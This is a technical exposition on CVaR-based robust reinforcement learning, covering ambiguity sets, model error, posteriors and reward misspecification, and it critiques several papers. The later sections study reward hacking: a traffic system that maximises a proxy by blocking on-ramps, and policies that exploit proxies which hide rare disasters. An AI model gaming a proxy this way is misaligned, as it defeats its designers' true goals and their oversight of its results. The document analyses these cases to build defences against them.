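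The guarantee limits the expected loss under Q, but a cautious user may also want to limit the CVaR under Q. That requires a smaller tail fraction. If the likelihood ratio of Q to P is at most κ, then

the largest CVaR at level β over all such Q = the CVaR at level β/κ under P.

The proof has two parts.

1. The CVaR at level β under Q is the largest expected loss over distributions R with R ≤ Q/β. Since Q ≤ κP, each such R satisfies R ≤ (κ/β)P, so the CVaR under Q cannot exceed the CVaR at level β/κ under P.
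2. Conversely, let R be the worst distribution for the CVaR at level β/κ. Then βR ≤ κP, and κP − βR is non-negative with total κ − β. Rescale this remainder to a distribution S, and let Q = βR + (1 − β)S. Because κ is at least 1, this Q stays within κP, and R ≤ Q/β. The CVaR at level β under this Q is therefore at least the expected loss under R.

For the four-outcome loss, CVaR at β = 0.5 is 13.6 if the model is correct. If the true probabilities may be up to twice the modelled ones, the level falls to 0.25 and the CVaR rises to 26.2. Under the worst distribution Q, a loss of 10 has probability 0.3 and a loss of 100 has probability 0.1.

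*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ni and Lai, 2024) uses the same formula for MDPs, but applies the cap κ to each transition and the CVaR to the total loss. The formula is wrong in that case because the ratios multiply along a trajectory. For the two fair coins of earlier sections, with β = 1 and κ = 2, the worst mean is 2, but the formula gives the static CVaR at 1/2, which is 1.5. The formula is correct if κ caps the ratio of whole trajectories, or if the cap applies at each step and the CVaR is nested.

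Their version for KL divergence fails even for a single step. It replaces the robust CVaR at level α, taken over a KL ball of radius log κ around the model, with the EVaR at level α/κ^(1/α). Suppose a coin flip costs 1 on heads and 0 on tails, and the probability of heads is 0.5 under the model but 0.6 in truth. The KL divergence of the true distribution from the model is then about 0.020, and we set log κ to that value. The CVaR at α = 0.6 under the true distribution is 1, but the formula gives about 0.97.

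Ni and Lai tried their method on a grid map with 80 obstacles. With α = 0.48 and κ = 2, they planned at level 0.24 and found a longer path. They used Chow and colleagues' value iteration, which has the flaw described in the section on computing CVaR policies. They show only planned paths and computed values, not runs under changed transitions, so the experiment does not test robustness.

### When P is an estimate

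The equivalence holds exactly for any P the planner uses, including a poor estimate. As in the opening section, 20 records of the four-outcome loss may well contain no loss of 100. A typical sample without one has eleven losses of 0, six of 1 and three of 10. Its CVaR at α = 0.5 is 3.6, below even the true mean of 6.8.

Sampling also biases the usual estimate of CVaR, although the estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows (Wang and Zhou, 2025, *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*). For losses, the estimate is too low on average because it uses the w that minimizes the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula on the sample. With ten records and α = 0.1, the estimate is the largest record. For the four-outcome loss, this averages 45.1, while the true CVaR is 55.

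A smaller α increases caution but leaves less data in the tail. This particularly affects policy-gradient methods, which improve a policy in small steps using sampled trajectories. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) notes that the usual CVaR version learns only from the worst trajectories. At α = 0.05, it uses five trajectories from a batch of 100 and discards any information about how to succeed in the other 95, a problem known as "blindness to success".

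### Experiments with changed conditions

CVaR can still help when the guarantee doesn't apply. Chow and colleagues computed a risk-neutral policy and a CVaR policy with α = 0.11 for a robot crossing a map of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles. Each move carried a penalty of 1, and a collision carried a penalty of 40. They then made 20 altered maps by moving each obstacle to a neighbouring cell with probability 0.5, and ran each policy 20 times on each map. The risk-neutral policy failed in more than 120 of its 400 runs, while the CVaR policy failed in 5. On successful runs, the average total penalty was 18.9 for the CVaR policy and 18.1 for the risk-neutral policy.

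The difference is large, though the 400 runs share only 20 maps. A likely explanation is that the CVaR policy kept its distance from obstacles because the robot sometimes slips, and the same distance protected it when the obstacles moved. The cap on the likelihood ratio does not explain the difference, because the model gives zero probability to a collision in a cell that it considers empty, so an obstacle moved there makes the ratio infinite. The best practical argument for CVaR as a defence against model error is that precautions against modelled bad luck often work against similar trouble that the model omits, as they may have here. The van example shows the opposite case, where the modelled risk and the real one lie on different routes.

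Foffano and colleagues trained policies on deliberately difficult trajectories from a diffusion model, which generates a whole trajectory by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. At each denoising step, their method pushes the trajectory towards lower returns. They intend the resulting distribution of trajectories to stay within the CVaR set, and they state conditions under which no trajectory's likelihood ratio exceeds 1/α.

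The conditions do not keep the density ratio at or below 1/α, as CVaR's ambiguity set requires. Each push by the adversary shifts the mean of a normal distribution, and the ratio of the shifted density to the original grows without limit in one tail. With one step and α = 0.1, the conditions allow a shift of 2.15 standard deviations, and the ratio then exceeds 10 for half of the draws from the shifted distribution. Confining trajectories to a bounded region, as the paper does, doesn't help if the region is wide. The conditions keep the KL divergence at or below log(1/α), so the shifted distribution belongs to EVaR's ambiguity set, not CVaR's.

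The experiments used five control tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. All agents trained for 1.5 million steps with fixed physics. At test time, Foffano and colleagues changed properties such as body mass, friction, gravity and motor strength. In most of these tests the adversarial method had higher returns than the alternatives, which included training over a range of physics settings. Its returns fell in some tasks when the changes were extreme, possibly because the diffusion model rarely generates trajectories like those.

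MuJoCo's physics is deterministic, so a heavier robot follows trajectories that the original simulator would not produce from the same actions. Exact CVaR in that simulator would give no guarantee against the added mass. The learned diffusion model spreads some probability around the trajectories in its training data, which may explain why training on the model's worst cases helps with moderate changes.

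Returns under the original physics matter for interpreting the result:

| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| adversarial diffusion | 3,280 | 4,126 | 4,358 |
| diffusion without an adversary (PolyGRAD) | 3,347 | 3,879 | 3,489 |
| PPO with a CVaR constraint | 2,596 | 2,173 | 2,164 |
| PPO, a standard learning method | 2,999 | 2,408 | 1,894 |
| TRPO, another standard method | 3,270 | 2,015 | 3,091 |

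On Walker, the adversarial method was already well ahead before the physics changed, so a lead afterwards may partly reflect better training. The evidence of robustness is clearer on Hopper, where PolyGRAD was slightly ahead of the adversarial method under the original physics but fell behind it when the physics changed. PPO and TRPO, which have no robustness objective, were also "surprisingly stable". A test of robustness should therefore compare a method with well-tuned ordinary training and report results before and after the change.

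### CVaR over a posterior on models

A more direct way to guard against model error is to apply CVaR across possible models. A Bayesian analyst updates a prior distribution over the models with data to get a posterior. The analyst then calculates the expected loss under each model and takes the CVaR of these expected losses across the posterior.

CVaR over the posterior can separate losses that have the same ordinary CVaR. For example, the die and the untested valve from the section on law invariance each cause a loss of 60 with probability 1/6. Suppose the valve's design is equally likely to be sound, so that it never fails, or faulty, so that it fails a third of the time. At α = 0.5, ordinary CVaR is 20 for both losses. CVaR over the posterior is 10 for the die, because its expected loss is 10 under every model, and 20 for the valve.

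The adversary can now raise the posterior probability of any model by a factor of up to 1/α. If the true model has a posterior probability of at least α, its expected loss cannot exceed the CVaR. With a continuum of models, the posterior probability that the true expected loss exceeds the CVaR is at most α. Both statements assume that the posterior covers the true model, so a family of models that all omit the loss of 1,000 gives no protection against it.

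Wang and Zhou apply CVaR to the posterior again at each step, so the adversary can pick a different model each time even though the real one stays fixed. For a fixed policy, they prove that the resulting value is lower than the true one on average and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations. At a tail fraction of 0.05, each step subtracts about 2.06 posterior standard deviations of the expected next value, before discounting. Four times as much data halves the amount subtracted. Ordinary CVaR with a fixed α does not adjust to the amount of data.

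A learning version of the method was tested on Frozen Lake, a game on a 4-by-4 grid with slippery ice and four holes. The player did not know the chances of slipping or of climbing out of a hole. The true game always belonged to the family of models, so the test concerned a lack of data, not a wrong family. After every ten moves, the method drew 1/α models from the posterior, where α is the tail fraction, and planned for the least favourable ones. With α at 0.5, 0.2 or 0.1, it lost less reward during learning than Thompson sampling, which plans with one randomly drawn model. The best of the four values tested was 0.01 when the player had a 10% chance per attempt of leaving a hole, but 0.2 when the chance was 60% or 80%. The most cautious setting, 0.01, took 253 seconds, compared with 10 for Thompson sampling.

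*Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests policies in changed environments. Taking CVaR over the posterior led to lower costs after the change than taking the mean, on both a coin-toss task and an inventory task. In the coin-toss task, the method also had a lower worst-case cost than ordinary Q-learning and nested CVaR in most of the 20 training stages.

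Guarding only against model doubt leaves the decision-maker neutral towards ordinary bad luck. Hau, Petrik and colleagues compared methods that address one kind of uncertainty, both or neither. Their measure was the EVaR of the return at a tail fraction of 0.01, where higher is better:

| Method is averse to | River swimming | Population control | Inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| both, using EVaR | 50 | −7,020 | 294 |
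| random outcomes only, using CVaR | 23 | −7,238 | 290 |
| model doubt only, using CVaR | 34 | −8,714 | 280 |
| neither | 7 | −7,259 | 287 |

The first method had an advantage because EVaR was its own objective. Of the two CVaR methods, the one that guarded against model uncertainty did better in the first task and worse in the other two. In the population task, model uncertainty was large but had little effect on the return, and a method that focused on it became too conservative.

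These tests used a newly drawn model at every step. Hau, Petrik and colleagues prove that, for the entropic measure and EVaR, risk aversion to both kinds of uncertainty then reduces to ordinary risk aversion under the average model. This result depends on redrawing the model at each step. Suppose a coin either always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal probability. If each toss uses a newly drawn coin, two tosses behave like tosses of a fair coin, and the CVaR of the number of heads at α = 1/2 is 1.5. If both tosses use the same coin, the number of heads is 0 or 2, and the CVaR is 2. A real system with a fixed but unknown fault resembles the second case, so planning with the average model understates its risk.

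### Robustness of one kind can worsen another

Some training methods provide robustness without CVaR. Entropy regularization, for example, gives an agent a bonus for varying its actions or the states it visits. In *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025) prove that a bonus for varied states gives a lower bound on the return under certain changes to the transitions. They also trained agents on an empty 8-by-8 grid and then blocked part of it with a large wall. Agents with this bonus reached the goal substantially more often than agents with only the action bonus or no bonus. When small obstacles were scattered evenly instead, agents with only the action bonus did slightly better.

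The same paper proves that either bonus can worsen CVaR by any amount. For every bonus strength, every tail fraction strictly between 0 and 1, and every number M, there is an MDP in which the regularized policy's CVaR is M worse than that of the policy with the best expected return.

The proof uses a choice between a safe action and a gamble with almost the same mean. For example, suppose the safe action always returns 0, and the gamble loses 9,000 with probability 0.1 and otherwise gains just under 1,000. The gamble's mean loss is slightly above zero, so an agent without an entropy bonus always takes the safe action and has a CVaR of 0. An agent with the bonus, which rewards varied actions, gambles almost half the time because the bonus outweighs the small drop in expected return. It then loses 9,000 with probability close to 5%, so its CVaR at α = 0.05 is close to 9,000. If we multiply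 the gamble's loss and gain by 1,000 but keep the difference in means equally small, the agent still gambles almost half the time, because the bonus depends on how varied the actions are and not on how much they can lose. Its CVaR then rises to nearly 9 million.

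## Judging a claim of robustness to a wrong reward

CVaR does not protect against a wrong loss function, because its adversary can change only the probabilities. A system can therefore satisfy every condition that the previous section sets on its transition probabilities and still pursue the wrong goal.

### A proxy that hides the disasters

Suppose that the designers can only measure a proxy loss, and that the system has to choose between two policies:

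| | Policy A, 95% of trajectories | Policy A, other 5% | Policy B, always |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy loss | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| True loss | 1 | 100 | 2 |

At α = 0.1, the CVaR of the proxy loss is 1 for A and 2 for B, so a risk-averse system picks A. But A's true loss has a mean of 5.95 and a CVaR of 50.5. The adversary behind the proxy CVaR shifts probability toward trajectories with a high proxy loss, so it puts all the probability on those with a proxy loss of 1 and none on the disasters.

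Lowering α does not help. A's proxy loss never exceeds 1, so every coherent risk measure assigns A at most 1 and B exactly 2.

A risk measure of the proxy becomes a guarantee only when the designers can also limit the error. By subadditivity,

ρ(true loss) ≤ ρ(proxy loss) + ρ(true loss − proxy loss).

For policy A, the error is 100 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise, so its CVaR is 50 and the bound is 51. If the proxy never understates the true loss by more than c, the last term of the bound is at most c. But to establish such a limit, designers would already have to know a lot about the true loss.

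### Putting the ambiguity in the reward

Robustness to a wrong reward requires an ambiguity set of loss functions. The decision-maker picks the policy whose largest expected loss over that set is smallest. If the set contains the proxy and the true loss, the worst-case expected loss is 5.95 for policy A and 2 for policy B, so the decision-maker picks B.

When the transition probabilities are known, this problem is easier than the one with uncertain transitions. Grand-Clément explains why in terms of visit frequencies. Let μ(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action a in state s. The expected total loss is the sum of μ(s, a) · c(s, a), where c is the loss per step, so it is linear in the frequencies and also in the losses. The frequencies that policies can achieve form a polytope, a set described by finitely many linear constraints. With K candidate loss functions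 c_1, …, c_K, the planner solves a linear programme:

minimise t over t and μ, subject to Σ μ(s, a) c_i(s, a) ≤ t for every i.

The set of possible rewards need not be rectangular. Uncertain transitions are harder to handle than uncertain rewards because changing one transition probability affects how often the system visits every later state, so the expected loss is not linear in the transition probabilities.

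If both the losses and the transition probabilities are uncertain, even evaluating a fixed policy can be NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. The difficulty arises when the loss depends on the next state, because an uncertain probability then multiplies an uncertain loss.

The best robust policy may have to randomise. Suppose there is one state and two actions. Under one loss function, the first action has a loss of 1 per step and the second has a loss of 0, and under the other function these losses are swapped. Always taking the same action gives a loss of 1 per step in the worst case, while choosing by coin toss gives an expected loss of 0.5 per step, or 5 in total with a discount factor of 0.9. An agent that can observe its losses learns after one step which function applies, so its expected total loss is only 0.5. This advantage disappears if the set of possible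 loss functions also contains mixtures of the two, because under an even mixture both actions have a loss of 0.5 and observing the losses doesn't help. Grand-Clément proves that for any convex and compact set, observing the rewards does not improve the best guarantee.

### CVaR over a posterior on rewards

A worst case gives a far-fetched loss function as much influence as a likely one. The designers can instead put a posterior distribution on the loss functions and take the CVaR of a policy's expected loss across it, as in the previous section's method for uncertain models. With K equally weighted draws from the posterior, the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula gives another linear programme:

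minimise w + Σ u_i / (αK) over w, u and μ, subject to u_i ≥ Σ μ(s, a) c_i(s, a) − w and u_i ≥ 0.

Suppose the designers give a 3% probability to the true loss in the example and 97% to the proxy. Policy A's loss averaged over the posterior is 1.10, so a risk-neutral designer picks A. At α = 0.1 the adversary raises the 3% to 30%, and A's CVaR is 0.3 × 5.95 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 2.45, so the cautious designer picks B. If the probability of the true loss is below 2.1%, the cautious designer also picks A.

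More data may not raise that probability. If people have judged only ordinary trajectories, on which the two loss functions agree, the probability stays at its prior value no matter how many judgments they give.

Comparisons between trajectories also determine only differences in loss. Subtracting 10 from every loss under the second function leaves all comparisons unchanged but changes A's expected loss under that function to −4.05 and B's to −8. The adversary then puts more weight on the proxy for both policies, and the choice switches from B back to A. Measuring every loss relative to a fixed reference policy removes this problem. With B as the reference, A's relative CVaR is 0.45 in both versions, so B remains the better choice. The designers must also fix the scale of each function, which comparisons may not determine either.

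### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Designers rarely have a list of candidate rewards, but they usually have a reason to think that their proxy works in ordinary conditions. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formalises this using a reference policy, such as typical human driving. The policy's visit frequencies, scaled to sum to 1, form a distribution, and a proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward under that distribution is r > 0. The paper defines reward hacking as what occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

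In their traffic simulation, the proxy is the average speed of all vehicles and the true reward is a short total commute. The two correlate when humans drive. A system that maximises average speed learns to block the motorway's on-ramps, so motorway traffic flows freely while cars on the ramps never move.

The definition gives a lower bound on the true reward of any new policy that visits only state-action pairs the reference policy visits. Let Y and Z be the proxy and true rewards, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Let L be the ratio of the new policy's visit frequencies to the reference policy's, and let χ² be the chi-square divergence, which is the variance of L. Let g be the mean of Y under the new policy, which is its proxy improvement in standard deviations.

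1. Under the reference policy, Y − rZ has mean 0 and variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r².
2. Under the new policy, its mean is its covariance with L. A covariance is at most the product of the standard deviations, here √(1 − r²) · √χ².
3. That mean is also g minus r times the true improvement. Rearranging gives

true improvement ≥ (g − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

The chi-square ball in the section on data led to the same covariance argument, but there the adversary chose L against a fixed loss, whereas here the agent chooses L and the reward is uncertain.

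Laidlaw and colleagues turn the bound into a training method, ORPO, which maximises the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ². They also prove that limiting how far the policy's action probabilities depart from the reference policy's, as the usual KL penalties do, gives no such bound in general. This is because a small change in the action at one state can lead the system to very different states later.

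### The worst reward at a given correlation

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, treat all rewards with correlation r as an ambiguity set and find the worst one exactly. Every such reward has the form Z = rY + √(1 − r²) · W, where W is uncorrelated with the proxy and has variance 1. The ratio L splits in the same way, into 1 + gY and a remainder with variance χ² − g². The adversary points W directly against the remainder, so the agent should choose the policy that maximises

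r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

This is the smallest true improvement consistent with the correlation. It is larger than Laidlaw and colleagues' bound except where both are zero. But both are positive exactly when g > √((1 − r²)χ²), so the max-min version does not guarantee improvement for any additional policies.

The two policies from the start of this section show how the bounds work. Treat each trajectory as a single choice, and suppose that the reference policy has losses of 1 and 2 equally often but also causes policy A's disaster once in 100,000 trajectories. The proxy's correlation with the true reward is then 0.84. Improvements in the table are in standard deviations under the reference policy:

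| Policy | Proxy improvement | χ² | Laidlaw and colleagues' bound | Max-min bound | True improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always a loss of 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| A | 1.10 | 251 | −8.77 | −7.55 | −7.55 |
| B | −1.00 | 1 | −1.82 | −0.85 | −0.85 |

A system that maximises the proxy picks A, but one that optimises either bound picks the policy that always has a loss of 1, because A makes the disaster 5,000 times as likely as it is under the reference policy.

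This protection depends on knowing r. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating it from state-action pairs for which the designers have true rewards, and using the lower end of a confidence interval. But a sample of 10,000 trajectories from this reference policy has a 90% chance of containing no disaster. In that case the proxy and true losses agree perfectly in the sample, so the estimate of r is 1 and the penalty disappears. The max-min objective then equals the proxy improvement, and the system picks A.

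The guarantee does not cover states and actions that the reference policy never visits. The correlation does not constrain the reward there, so the adversary can make it arbitrarily low. This limit is analogous to the one that absolute continuity places on reweighting.

For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy improves both the proxy and the true reward, but neither bound is positive for any policy, so neither can be used to certify an improvement. In one of these cases, at least half of the proxy's variation comes from the starting state, which no policy can change. If r is correct, a system that truly maximises either bound never does worse than the reference policy, because both bounds are always 0 for the reference policy.

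### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested ORPO on traffic control, pandemic lockdowns, insulin dosing, a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes, and a language model trained against a small reward model, with a larger one as the true reward. In all five, maximising the proxy without a penalty gave a lower true reward than the reference policy, while adding the chi-square penalty gave a higher one. For insulin dosing, the true reward was −47.6 thousand with the chi-square penalty, compared with −72.6 thousand for the reference policy and −73.4 thousand with a KL penalty on actions. These results use the penalty strength that gave each method the highest true reward, which a real designer could not observe.

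Liu and colleagues compared their max-min method with ORPO in the same environments. They also ran a version of ORPO that estimates the ratio L more accurately. The last two columns show the worst improvement over all rewards with the assumed correlation, in standard deviations:

| Environment | Reference, true reward | ORPO | ORPO, better ratios | Max-min | ORPO, worst case | Max-min, worst case |
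|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.1 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | – | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The max-min policies earned more true reward than the reference policy in all five environments, but less than ORPO in three of them. Their worst cases were better than ORPO's in all five, although ORPO with better ratios did best on tomatoes, at −1.09.

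All the worst cases in the table are negative, whereas the reference policy scores 0 on the same measure. The reference policy is therefore better than any of the trained policies by the method's own objective. The experiments do show gains in true reward, but the theorem does not guarantee them.

A narrower ambiguity set can give a positive guarantee. In a second version, Liu and colleagues assume the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. The worst case over such rewards was 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for the pandemic when they used the proxy's features. It fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when they used the true reward's features, some of which the proxy omits.

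The worst-case figures also leave out trajectories with state-action pairs that the reference policy never visited. On the tomato task, the max-min policy spent about 0.001% of its time in such pairs. If the reward there were a million standard deviations below average, the worst-case figure would fall by another 10 standard deviations. For the pandemic and insulin tasks, the network that estimates L found no unvisited pairs, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed some.

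The results also depend heavily on the assumed r. On the tomato task, the true reward was 8.24 with r = 0.4 but 0.16 with r = 0.7, far below the reference policy's 5.96. Liu and colleagues say they chose the r with the best worst case, but r = 0.2 had a better worst case on this task (−0.72) and a lower true reward. Comparing worst cases across values of r is also questionable, because each value defines a different set of rewards.

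### Flipped preference labels

A reward can also be wrong because the human judgments behind it are wrong. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study a system that learns from comparisons how to achieve a good static CVaR. In each of K episodes, a person says whether the system's trajectory is better than a fixed reference trajectory. An adversary sees each answer and can flip up to C of them in total, and the system is given an upper bound on C. They assume that the true reward is linear in d known features and that the probability of each answer is a known function of the difference in reward.

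The method gives less weight to comparisons that involve poorly understood combinations of features, where one false answer could distort the estimate most. This limits the influence of each flip, so the system can enlarge its confidence set of rewards just enough to allow for C of them. It then plans for the most favourable reward in the set, which encourages exploration. The guarantee therefore concerns the total shortfall in CVaR over all episodes compared with the best policy, not the safety of any single episode. Apart from logarithmic factors and smaller terms, the shortfall with known transitions is at most of order

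(d/κ) · √(K/α) + dC/(κα),

where κ is the smallest slope of the function that turns reward differences into answer probabilities. Reducing α from 0.2 to 0.05 doubles the first term and quadruples the second. Greater caution makes false answers more costly here, because CVaR can multiply the weight of an error on a bad trajectory by up to 1/α.

Ni and Lai ran 6,000 episodes of a two-step problem with α = 0.2 and 20 flipped answers. Their method's average total shortfall was about 2,600 to 2,700 under four kinds of attack, compared with 5,370 to 5,500 for a version that weights all comparisons equally. A method that ignored corruption sometimes had a smaller shortfall, but with 80 flips, or 1.3% of the answers, its confidence set excluded the true reward in every trial.

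The bound is useful only if the share of false answers shrinks toward zero. Suppose people compare one of policy A's trajectories with one of B's and cannot see the disasters. They prefer A's trajectory every time and are wrong in 5% of comparisons. C then grows in proportion to K, so the bound on the average shortfall per episode does not fall to zero, however long the system learns.
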